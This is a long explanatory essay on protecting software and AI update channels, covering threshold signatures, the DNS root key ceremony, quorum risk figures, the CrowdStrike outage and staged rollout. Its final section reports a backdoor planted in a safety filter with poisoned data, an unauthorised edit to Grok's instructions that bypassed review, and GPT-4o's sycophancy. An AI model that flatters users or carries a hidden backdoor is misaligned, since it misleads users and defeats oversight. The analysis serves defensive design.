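Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the usual method of splitting a key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The holders receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (from 13) and 5 (from 16).

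If holders 1 and 3 meet, they see that the line goes from 10 to 5 in two steps. The difference is −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret exactly one line passes through height 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, 8 with a slope of 2, or 9 with a slope of 1. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, and in general a quorum of k needs a polynomial whose highest power is k − 1. Real systems replace the modulus 11 with a prime number of about 77 digits.

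The scheme has two gaps. The dealer knows the secret, and so does whoever rebuilds it.

### How FROST signs without rebuilding the key

FROST, a protocol by Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg, closes the second gap. It produces Schnorr signatures, which many devices can already check. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification in 2024 as RFC 9591.

In an example with the same shares, each public value is a power of 2, reduced to its remainder after division by 23. Because 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers repeat every 11 steps, so the holders use remainders after division by 11 in their own sums. The secret key is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128. Finding 7 from 13 is easy here but infeasible with numbers of realistic size.

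Holders 1 and 3, whose shares are 10 and 5, want to sign. Their weights are 7 and 5, which are public and depend only on who is taking part. The weighted shares add up to 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, and the remainder after dividing by 11 is the secret, 7. The holders do this sum inside the signature, in two rounds, and never openly.

In round one, each holder picks two random numbers to use only once, keeps them secret, and sends a coordinator 2 raised to each number. Holder 1 picks 4 and 1 and sends 16 and 2. Holder 3 picks 1 and 3 and sends 2 and 8.

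Round two produces the signature:

1. The coordinator sends both holders the message and the full list of numbers from round one.
2. Each holder hashes these to get a "binding factor" for every participant. Suppose they are 2 for holder 1 and 3 for holder 3.
3. Each holder combines the list into one number, (16 × 2²) × (2 × 8³) = 65,536, which leaves 9.
4. They hash that 9 with the public key and the message to get a challenge. Suppose it is 3.
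5. Holder 1 replies with 4 + (1 × 2) + (7 × 10 × 3) = 216, which leaves 7. Holder 3 replies with 1 + (3 × 3) + (5 × 5 × 3) = 85, which leaves 8.
6. The coordinator adds the replies to get 15, which leaves 4. The signature is the pair (9, 4).

The drone computes 2^4 = 16. It then computes 9 × 13³ = 19,773, which also leaves 16, and accepts the update.

The random numbers hide each holder's share, so a holder who keeps reusing them reveals the share. The binding factors tie each reply to one message and one group. Without them, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the replies into a signature on a message nobody had approved.

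The coordinator cannot forge a signature but can refuse to finish one. If a participant drops out halfway, the others have to start again with a replacement. The only method RFC 9591 sets out for creating key shares uses a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key. The holders can avoid a dealer by each drawing a random polynomial and sending the others points on it. The key is then the sum of the polynomials' secret constant terms, and nobody ever knows it.

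A finished FROST signature does not show which key-share holders took part. Investigators of an unlawful update to police robots would want to know, so a police force that uses FROST also needs a trustworthy record of each signing session.

### Standards and quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and Schnorr signatures. Nobody has built one, but weapons can stay in service for decades. In August 2024 the US agency NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist such computers, including ML-DSA.

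Splitting an ML-DSA signing key among several holders is difficult because the signer must discard any candidate signature that would leak information about the key. A group would have to decide which to discard without showing each other their parts. *Threshold Raccoon* (2024), by Rafael del Pino and colleagues, describes a related scheme that works for groups of up to 1,024, but a device built to check ML-DSA would reject its signatures. Other researchers have since proposed ways for small groups to produce standard ML-DSA signatures. NIST has invited cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for public study but has not yet issued a threshold standard.

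Drone makers can already require several people to sign each update separately. A mid-strength ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes, so five add about 17 kilobytes to an update that may be hundreds of megabytes. Separate signatures also show who signed.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for creating or using an important key. One takes place every three months for the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010 computers have been able to check signatures on the directory's entries, and each check leads back to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates that key through a body called IANA and uses it only to approve other keys. Verisign, an American company, holds the working key that signs the top-level entries.

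The DNS root key is stored whole inside a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, so it is not a threshold key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to unlock the module, and they must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. Only the backups use secret sharing. IANA encrypts them with another key and divides that key among seven other outsiders, five of whom must cooperate to rebuild it.

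IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides physical access as well. Each officer has a key to a safe deposit box that contains their smartcard, but the box opens only with a second key, which the ceremony administrator holds. One employee knows the combination to the safe that holds the module, another knows the combination to the safe that holds the boxes, and nobody may do both jobs. The administrator may not enter the ceremony room without an internal witness. Auditors and other outsiders also watch the ceremony.

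Duane Wessels of Verisign describes a typical ceremony in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023):

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the keys it wants approved for the next quarter.
2. Staff take the module, the cards and a laptop out of the safes. The laptop starts from a DVD that nobody can write to.
3. The officers' cards activate the module.
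4. The laptop reads Verisign's file and displays its hash as a list of words. One began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".
5. A Verisign representative, after proving their identity and employment, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the screen.
6. The administrator tells the program to sign, and IANA later returns the signatures to Verisign.

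Anyone can check much of this. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script for the ceremony held on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, along with a copy with notes from the day, footage from three cameras, the logs and the laptop's operating system.

IANA holds each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, so if too few officers come, it has about a month to try again. An urgent security patch for drones could not wait for a quarterly meeting, so a drone maker would probably reserve the ceremony for its root key, as the DNS does. The quorum would then not review everyday updates, and whoever controlled the update key could send a bad one until the root holders replaced that key.

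### Changing the root key in October 2026

ICANN first replaced the root key in October 2018 and had planned to replace it every three years. The pandemic forced officers to attend ceremonies remotely, and new hardware later required another new key, according to ICANN. ICANN published this key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Servers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. Before the change, more than 95% of the servers that report their status had adopted the new key.

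IANA's logs for the August ceremony list separate signing runs for going ahead with the change, postponing it and backing out. Under the procedure, ICANN can reverse a change until it revokes the old key.

The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan but that it was looking into reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain name registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages but cited two complaints from support forums. One administrator said that servers with older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed names and that email had got stuck. Another user said that his ASUS router had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

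So even a well-run change, announced far in advance, can leave some machines without the new key. A drone that spent those 21 months in a crate would still trust only the old key, and a technician might have to install the new one by hand. The DNS will soon go through another key change. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate a key of another type, ECDSA, in 2027 and retire the present RSA key in 2029. A large quantum computer could break both types.

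### How much protection a quorum gives

Suppose that each of five holders is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a bad update gets through if at least three are corrupt. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

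If an update needs signatures from three of five key holders, and each holder is independently compromised with probability 0.1, the chance that at least three are compromised is 0.86%, against 10% for a single holder. If each holder is instead unavailable with probability 0.1, there is the same 0.86% chance that at least three are unavailable, which blocks the update.

| Rule | Corrupt holders can approve a bad update | Absences block a good update |
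|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to sign an update protects better against both corruption and stalled updates than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five makes corruption very unlikely to succeed but would stall about 40% of updates.

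The right-hand column understates the chance of a stall if corrupt holders also refuse to sign good updates. Each holder then fails to sign with probability 0.19, and the 3-of-5 rule stalls about 5% of the time. On the original assumptions, corrupt officers could meet the DNS's 3-of-7 rule 2.6% of the time, and the rule would stall only 0.02% of the time. The DNS rule favours keeping the directory running over blocking corrupt officers, and the safes, witnesses and second box keys provide some of the missing protection.

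All these figures assume that the holders are corrupt or honest independently of one another. Suppose instead that one official appoints all five, is corrupt with probability 0.1 and, if corrupt, appoints only people who will obey. The 3-of-5 and 5-of-5 rules then both fail at least 10% of the time. The 3-of-5 rule fails about 10.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single holder, because an honest official may still happen to appoint three corrupt people.

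If there is a 2% chance that somebody gains control of all five signers at once, perhaps through a shared employer, the 3-of-5 rule fails 2.8% of the time. Adding more signers whom the same employer can pressure would never bring the failure rate below 2%.

### Signers from separate institutions

Requiring signatures from several institutions makes it less likely that one person controls enough signers to approve an update. Suppose that three institutions have three signers each. If any three of the nine signatures are enough, the head of one institution could get an update through by ordering all three of their staff to sign. If each head independently has a 10% chance of doing this, the rule fails 27% of the time. Requiring one signer from each institution cuts this to 0.1%, because all three heads would have to give the order.

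A plain 7-of-9 rule gives the same protection against capture, since two institutions can supply only six signers. The rules differ in how well they work when individuals are corrupt or absent, each of which again has a probability of 0.1 per person.

| Rule | Captured institutions can approve | Corrupt individuals can approve | Absences block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 27% | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
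| Any 7 of 9 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| One from each institution | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Two from each institution | 0.1% | 0.002% | 8.2% |

Requiring one signer from each institution suits urgent repairs, since any of an institution's three key holders can sign for it, though one corrupt holder in each is then enough to approve a harmful update. Requiring two from each prevents this but causes more delays. Except under the 3-of-9 rule, any one institution can block every update, whether it has been captured or honestly objects.

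With separate signatures, the device needs a list showing which institution each key belongs to. With a shared key, the holders can split the key into three parts that add up to the whole, one for each institution, and each institution can then divide its part among its staff using Shamir's method.

### How a quorum can still fail

**Signers may approve what they cannot read.** The words that the Verisign representative reads out prove that IANA has the file Verisign sent, but not that its contents are sound. A file of model weights is even harder to judge. Five people who received the altered Orion update from the same build server would all have seen the same hash and could all have signed in good faith. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* makes a similar point about the DNS, that seven cardholders following one mistaken script do not provide seven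 independent judgements. Signers add more protection if each builds the software or tests the model separately before the meeting.

**An attacker can change what signers see.** In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wallet required several people to approve each transfer. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transfers, so the signers saw a routine payment when they were approving a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Requiring several signers did not prevent the theft because they all relied on the same page.

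Everyone at the DNS ceremony also looks at the same screen. A tampered laptop could display the right words while giving the module something else to sign. To guard against this, IANA publishes the laptop's operating system and its hash so that outsiders can inspect it. Verisign also checks the results before using them, but it could not check an extra signature that it never received. Signers would be safer with separate devices, from different suppliers, that each calculate the hash.

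**Someone may force the holders to sign.** A quorum helps because the attacker has to reach several people, and it helps more if they live in different countries. The DNS officers have further protection because their cards stay in IANA's buildings, so a kidnapper would get only the key to a box. But this makes the buildings more important, and both are in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. A government that seized one site could in principle drill open three boxes and use the cards without asking any officer. Holders who keep their shares at home avoid that risk, but someone could threaten them there with no camera or witness present.

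If recovering a secret takes five of its seven shares, losing three makes it unrecoverable from the rest. IANA therefore asks its holders to prove every year that they still have their shares. It also keeps working copies of the root key in its hardware security modules. A drone maker that lost too many shares and had no such copy would have to replace the public key on each machine by hand. Keeping a complete spare key in a safe would avoid this, but anyone who could open the safe could then sign alone.

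**Someone can change the list of signers.** A minister who can dismiss and replace key holders needs only three loyal appointments to meet a 3-of-5 rule. TUF guards against this by requiring the existing holders to approve any new list. A waiting period, or a limit of one replacement a year, would give others time to object. IANA's policy for the DNS puts the operator's own security staff in charge of the list of crypto officers, so the officers' independence depends partly on the organisation they are supposed to check.

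Threshold schemes make it easier to replace key holders but harder to remove the old ones. The holders can issue new shares of the same key to a new group without changing anything on the drones. In the earlier example, they would draw another line that also starts at 7, say y = 7 + 5x, and hand out 1, 6 and 0. But the old shares, 10, 2 and 5, still lie on the old line, so any two dismissed holders who kept theirs could recover the key. Deleting the old shares would prevent this, but nobody can prove that a holder has kept no copy. The only certain way to shut out dismissed holders is to replace the public key on every drone.

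**Emergency rules can weaken the quorum.** IANA's policy allows the operator to sign further ahead than usual if it has reason to fear that later ceremonies cannot take place. The operator then stores the signatures and releases them as they fall due. IANA and Verisign must consent, their executives must approve, and the officers must still unlock the module. Once the officers have unlocked it, they cannot withdraw their approval for the months ahead.

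## The CrowdStrike outage and staged rollout

A quorum guards against a dishonest signer, but five honest signers can still approve a faulty file. A small faulty file that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The crashes were accidental, and they hit police forces and emergency call centres. The SolarWinds attackers never shut down their victims' servers.

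### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates it. New versions of the sensor contain new code. Between versions, the company sends out content files that tell the existing code what to look for, so the company can respond to a new kind of attack without releasing a new version of the sensor.

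A content file works like a set of completed search forms. The blank form is part of the sensor and has a fixed number of fields. To catch a new attack, an analyst enters a pattern in each field, and the sensor compares those patterns with activity on the computer. If a field doesn't matter, the analyst enters a wildcard, which matches anything.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a form for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to one another. The form had 21 fields, but according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

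The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because nothing needed the missing value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked up a value for it. A stress test in March passed for a similar reason, and the four forms the company sent to customers in March and April worked. On 19 July it released two more, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. A checking program had passed both before release because it compared them with the written definition of the form, which called for 21 values, and not with the code, which supplied 20.

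The sensor on customers' computers then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of a piece of text, but the address was invalid. Because this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the fault crashed the whole computer, whereas Windows would have closed only the faulty program if it had been an ordinary one. A one-line check of the list's length would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added such a check on 25 July.

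### Why withdrawing the file did not help

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline during that time were not affected, nor were those running macOS or Linux.

The withdrawal could do little for computers that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the file to disk, and its kernel driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early. A crashed computer would therefore restart, load the sensor, read the file and crash again before it could download a good version. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the recommended repair, which was to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. Staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected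 by CrowdStrike update outage*.

More than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery took about ten days, although the faulty update was distributed for only 78 minutes. Oklahoma's state government took a week to restore 819 servers and 10,000 other machines, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

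The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers include many organisations that run critical services. An intruder who wanted to disable a country would care less about how many machines an update channel reaches than about who depends on them.

### Emergency calls and police

Authorities in roughly half of US states received reports of trouble with computer-aided dispatch, the software emergency operators use to log calls and send out crews, according to an official of the national association of state 911 administrators quoted in Communications Daily's *Global IT Outage Affected 911 Systems, Broadcasters, Nielsen* (2024). In most of the documented cases, people could still call 911, and operators took down the details by hand. Police in Aurora, Colorado, dispatched officers manually from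 about 10:30 p.m. until 2 a.m., according to Denver7. OPB's *Global CrowdStrike outage affects Portland tech systems* (2024) reported that the mayor of Portland, Oregon, declared an emergency at about 3 a.m. and that the dispatch system was working again by 6 a.m.

Some 911 callers could not get through during the outage. Police in Middletown, Ohio, warned that they were not receiving 911 calls and gave out other numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. Alaska's state troopers did the same, and reported normal service across the state by about 6:45 a.m. In New Hampshire, operators could see calls arriving from about 1 a.m. but could not answer them. They called 49 people back, and the state switched to a backup process at 3:30 a.m.

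The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the outage kept police in Columbus, Ohio, from looking up law enforcement records or number plates from their cars, and kept firefighters there from receiving dispatch details in their vehicles. In Ocean City, Maryland, it affected alarms that automatically alert the fire department.

Preparation made some difference. Iowa's security team identified the faulty file at 12:30 a.m. and applied a temporary fix 34 minutes later, before CrowdStrike's official one. The team kept the damage to fewer than a fifth of the devices in the state's executive departments. New Hampshire's 911 director told Communications Daily that he had thought he was prepared, but that the outage was the "one thing you have no control over at all".

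Most of these services recovered overnight because people could do the work without the computers. A police force that had replaced patrol officers with robots would have no pen-and-paper method to fall back on. The telephone networks also kept running, which an attacker might not have allowed. But an attacker would first have to get a harmful file into the update channel, whereas CrowdStrike's own staff put this one there during their normal work.

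### Why the file took a faster path

CrowdStrike had careful procedures for releasing software, but it didn't apply them to this file.

| | New sensor version | Content file, before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's category | Code | Configuration data |
| Microsoft certification | For every version | None of its own |
| Order of release | CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters, then everyone | Everyone at once |
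| Could customers stay behind? | Yes, by one or two versions | No |

Microsoft's certification tests used only the content files that were current at the time, so they could not have covered a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. Customers that deliberately ran an older version of the sensor also gained no protection if that version was 7.11 or later, because they received the new content file at the same time as everyone else.

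CrowdStrike stresses, accurately, that a content file "is not code or a kernel driver", but the file determined what the code in the kernel tried to do. Given the choice, engineers under pressure will also tend to put a change in whichever category has fewer checks. Much of what matters in a drone or police robot could count as data in the same way, including its maps, detection thresholds and AI model weights. A safer rule would base the level of checking on the worst thing a change could make the machine do.

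The American and Australian governments adopted part of this idea. In October 2024, CISA, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published a guide to releasing software safely, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) introduced by citing the CrowdStrike outage. The guide advises software makers to put both code and configuration changes through defined phases, as SecurityWeek reported, but makers can ignore it.

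### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, a maker releases an update to a few machines first and widens the release only if they keep working properly. A maker with 10,000 robots in service might begin with a canary group of 100. If those robots are still working after a set waiting time, the update goes to a ring of 1,000 and later to a ring of the other 8,900.

Before the rollout starts, the maker chooses which health signals to watch, such as crashes, restarts, battery use and the number of objects the cameras flag, and sets a limit for each. If a ring exceeds a limit, the rollout halts automatically and the robots in that ring go back to the previous version. Automation matters because an engineer who has promised a release by Friday may be inclined to explain away a bad number.

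Amazon typically waits at least an hour after a release reaches the first machine, at least 12 hours after it reaches the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group, according to company guidance quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*. The second group therefore receives the release at least 13 hours after the first machine does. Amazon also waits until customers have used the new code a certain number of times, because errors cannot show up in code that nobody has run.

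The health signals have to account for machines that stop reporting. A computer stuck in a cycle of crashes sends no error message, so the canary group may seem healthy if the maker looks only at the reports that arrive. CrowdStrike later measured its recovery by counting the sensors online, and the same count in the first few minutes would have exposed the fault. The count is a weaker signal for drones that are often out of radio contact, because gaps in their reporting may be normal.

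### What a canary group can find

The chance of catching a fault depends on how many machines are in the canary group and how often the fault appears. Let p be the probability that a machine shows the fault during the waiting time, and n the number of machines in the group. One machine stays healthy with probability 1 − p, so all n stay healthy with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is therefore

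1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Fault appears on | 20 canaries | 100 canaries | 1,000 canaries | 5,000 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine in 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 machine in 100 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 machine in 1,000 | 2% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |

CrowdStrike would have needed very few canaries, the machines that receive an update first, to detect the fault. Even if the file had crashed only half the machines that received it, there would have been a 99.9% chance of at least one crash in a group of ten.

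A police force with 200 robots can only have a small canary group, which will probably miss a rare fault. But a fault that affects 1 machine in 1,000 would probably not affect any of the force's 200 robots anyway. A fault that disables most of the robots is a greater danger, and a canary group of 20 would almost certainly reveal it.

These percentages are too optimistic for rare faults, because they assume that somebody notices a single failure and blames the update, when machines also fail for other reasons. If 1 machine in 500 crashes on a normal day, a group of 5,000 will have about ten crashes a day without any update. A fault that hits 1 in 1,000 adds about five more, making 15, but the group would have 15 or more crashes about one day in twelve even without the fault. The maker would have to wait longer or use a bigger group to be sure.

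The canaries also have to resemble the rest of the fleet. If a fault appears only on robots with a particular camera, and no canary has that camera, the canary group will not show the fault, however common it is elsewhere. Similarly, canaries in a warm warehouse would miss a fault that appears only when robots work in snow.

Code that stays dormant throughout the waiting time also makes p zero, so the formula gives 1 − 1^n, which is zero for a group of any size. SUNBURST's delay could therefore have let it pass a staged rollout undetected. CrowdStrike's faulty sensor code, which supplied only 20 values, passed through the company's normal staged rollout in February without crashing any machine, because no content file yet used the 21st field.

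Staged rollout is a good defence against accidents and hurried intruders, but it does little against a patient saboteur who can get code past the reviewers. The saboteur can set the update to act on a later date, so a longer wait between stages is little help.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made its tests use real patterns in every field, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. It also began releasing content files in stages. According to SecurityWeek, a company vice-president told a House subcommittee in September 2024 that these files now went out to progressively larger groups of computers and that changes could be reversed.

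According to CrowdStrike's own account, *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 customers could set different update schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or lock a machine to one version of the content. The company also says the sensor could detect repeated crashes and switch to safe mode automatically.

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) lists staged updates and incident response tests among the commitments that security vendors must make to be members of its partner programme. Microsoft also built Quick Machine Recovery, which can fetch a repair from Windows Update when a computer fails to start. The feature is on by default in home editions of Windows, but administrators decide whether to turn it on for managed business computers. A police force that had not turned it on before an outage like the one in 2024 would still have to repair its computers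 by hand.

The most ambitious change is a platform that lets security products monitor Windows and block threats without running their own code in the kernel. Microsoft released it on 17 November 2026, according to its *What's next* (2026). CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, alongside its kernel protection. A year earlier, the company had argued that security products still needed kernel access because attackers operate there too. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and that a security product outside the kernel can still freeze or apply a wrong rule.

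Both Microsoft measures reduce the damage that one security vendor can do, but they increase reliance on Microsoft. Competing products will depend on the same Windows component to see what is happening on a computer. Quick Machine Recovery is another update channel, and it can reach machines that are otherwise out of action. Whoever controlled it could repair millions of computers at once or refuse to repair them.

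### The cost of waiting

While a maker delays an update, attackers can exploit the flaw it would fix. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers took five days on average to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. CrowdStrike argued in a 2026 press release that advanced AI models were revealing a surge of new vulnerabilities, and cited intruders who needed only 27 seconds to move on from the first computer they entered. CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attacks, so it has reason to emphasise speed. The 27-second figure is also a poor argument for faster updates, because no maker could write and send one in that time.

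Suppose that attackers take over 1% of the unpatched machines in a fleet of 10,000 every day. If a staged rollout delays the repair by three days, about 300 machines are lost. Releasing the repair to everyone immediately prevents that loss, but if one update in 100 disables the entire fleet, the average loss is 100 machines per update. Immediate release is therefore better on average.

However, that average comes from ninety-nine updates that do no harm and one that stops all 10,000 machines on the same day. A chain of shops might accept that risk, but a police force might rather lose 300 machines here and there than risk having none working on the night of an attempted coup.

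A much shorter wait avoids most of this conflict. On the same assumptions, about four machines would be lost during an hour's delay. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers so quickly that a canary group could have exposed the fault well within that hour. Slow faults, such as a memory leak or a model that misses one type of vehicle at dusk, are harder to handle because they take days to detect, which is too long to delay an urgent repair.

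The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires makers, where applicable, to have security updates install automatically within an appropriate time unless the user opts out, and to let users postpone them. Under the law as adopted, this duty applies from December 2027. According to the preamble, automatic updates may not suit professional networks, especially critical and industrial ones, where they could interfere with operations. The Act also exempts products developed exclusively for defence or national security, so it would not cover purpose-built military drones. The rule does not require every machine to receive an update at the same moment, so a maker could comply and still release in stages.

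### Who may skip the stages, and who goes last

Most makers will want a way to release an urgent repair faster than usual. Amazon Web Services' *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists skipping steps through manual emergency procedures among common bad practices. Intruders can use an emergency route to skip the same steps, and people get into the habit of using it. CrowdStrike sent all its content files by the fast route, whether or not they were urgent. The 19 July file was a routine release meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

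Staged rollout offers less protection if the maker's server decides which machines receive an update, because an employee or intruder who controls that server can put every machine in the first ring. Delays that the machines enforce themselves are harder to bypass. If each server running cPGuard had waited a random time of up to a day before installing anything, the fake update, which was available for about 70 minutes, would have reached only about one in twenty of the servers it actually hit. Such delays also slow genuine repairs unless someone can order the machines to shorten the wait. That power would be safer with people who do not also issue the updates.

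The order of the rings is another source of power. Machines in the last ring have the best protection against a faulty update, because everyone else has already tested it, but they keep known security holes the longest. Many customers would choose to be last, and if they all did, nobody would find the faults before the update reached everyone. For a company's computers, this is mainly a question of fairness and cost.

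In a staged rollout to armed forces, the order of updates could determine who still has working equipment. If one ministry set the order for the army, the police and the presidential guard, and put the guard last, an update that disabled machines within an hour would hit the army first. The automatic halt, working as designed, would then stop the update before it reached the guard, and the ministry could call the failure an accident.

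Choosing each ring's members by lottery from all three forces would prevent this and give the canary group a fair mix of equipment. Commanders might object that a lottery can take machines from a unit during an operation. Letting each commander, rather than the ministry, decide whether to postpone an update for a day or two would meet that objection.

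## Updates that change how an AI model behaves

The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed computers, so their owners soon knew that something was wrong. An update to an AI system can change what thousands of machines do without crashing any of them. The update may change only a single sentence or number, and how many people review it before release depends on which layer of the system it affects.

### Who approves changes to each layer

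Changes to a model's weights usually get the most scrutiny. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a new version of ChatGPT's model. Automated tests measure its ability and safety, experienced staff try it out, and then a small number of users receive it.

Standing instructions are much quicker to change, because an engineer can edit the text in a minute. The new text applies to every conversation. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a review process for such edits in 2025, but someone got around it.

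Filters are often small models, and the company's safety staff normally maintain them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to install a backdoor in a filter. The filter was otherwise almost as strong as before, so testers attacking it could have missed the change.

Many systems also retrieve data while they work, such as a list of wanted vehicles or a web page. Whoever maintains that data can change the system's behaviour without touching its software. Their employer may not consider this an update, much as CrowdStrike's content files bypassed the certification required for new sensor versions. In July 2025 Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. xAI called this unintended. While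 Grok did this, Musk could in principle have changed some of its answers by publishing a post.

An administrator at the organisation that uses an AI system often controls its tool permissions. Suppose a police force's AI assistant can draft an order to lock a building's doors, but an officer has to send it. If the administrator changes one setting from "ask" to "allow", the assistant can send the order without the officer. The model's weights stay the same, so it would still pass all its earlier tests.

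The operator's staff may also set the decision thresholds, since they deal with the false alarms. If cameras compare passers-by with a watch list, a technician could raise the threshold above the highest possible score. The alerts would then stop, although every camera would still be online and appear to work normally.

A police force that required several signatures for new weights, but let one technician edit the other layers, would leave the easier routes open.

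### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for the version of Grok that answers users on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that one of these questions came from a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics, and that the behaviour lasted a few hours.

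VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement. xAI said an unauthorised edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and circumvented its review process. The company did not say who made the edit, how they avoided review, or how many people saw the replies.

xAI announced three controls. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch Grok's answers. Publication resembles the transparency logs for software releases, but it is weaker if xAI alone decides what to post. Readers can't confirm that the published text is the text Grok is using.

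xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In July, two months after the new controls, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the chatbot's instructions, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Either reviewers had approved that directive and misjudged its effect, or the new checks had failed.

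### The ChatGPT update that its test users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. AI developers call this sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI did not intend the change. It had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

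OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their response. That group served the same purpose as the canary machines in a staged rollout. It failed to expose the fault because OpenAI was measuring users' approval, which sycophancy can increase.

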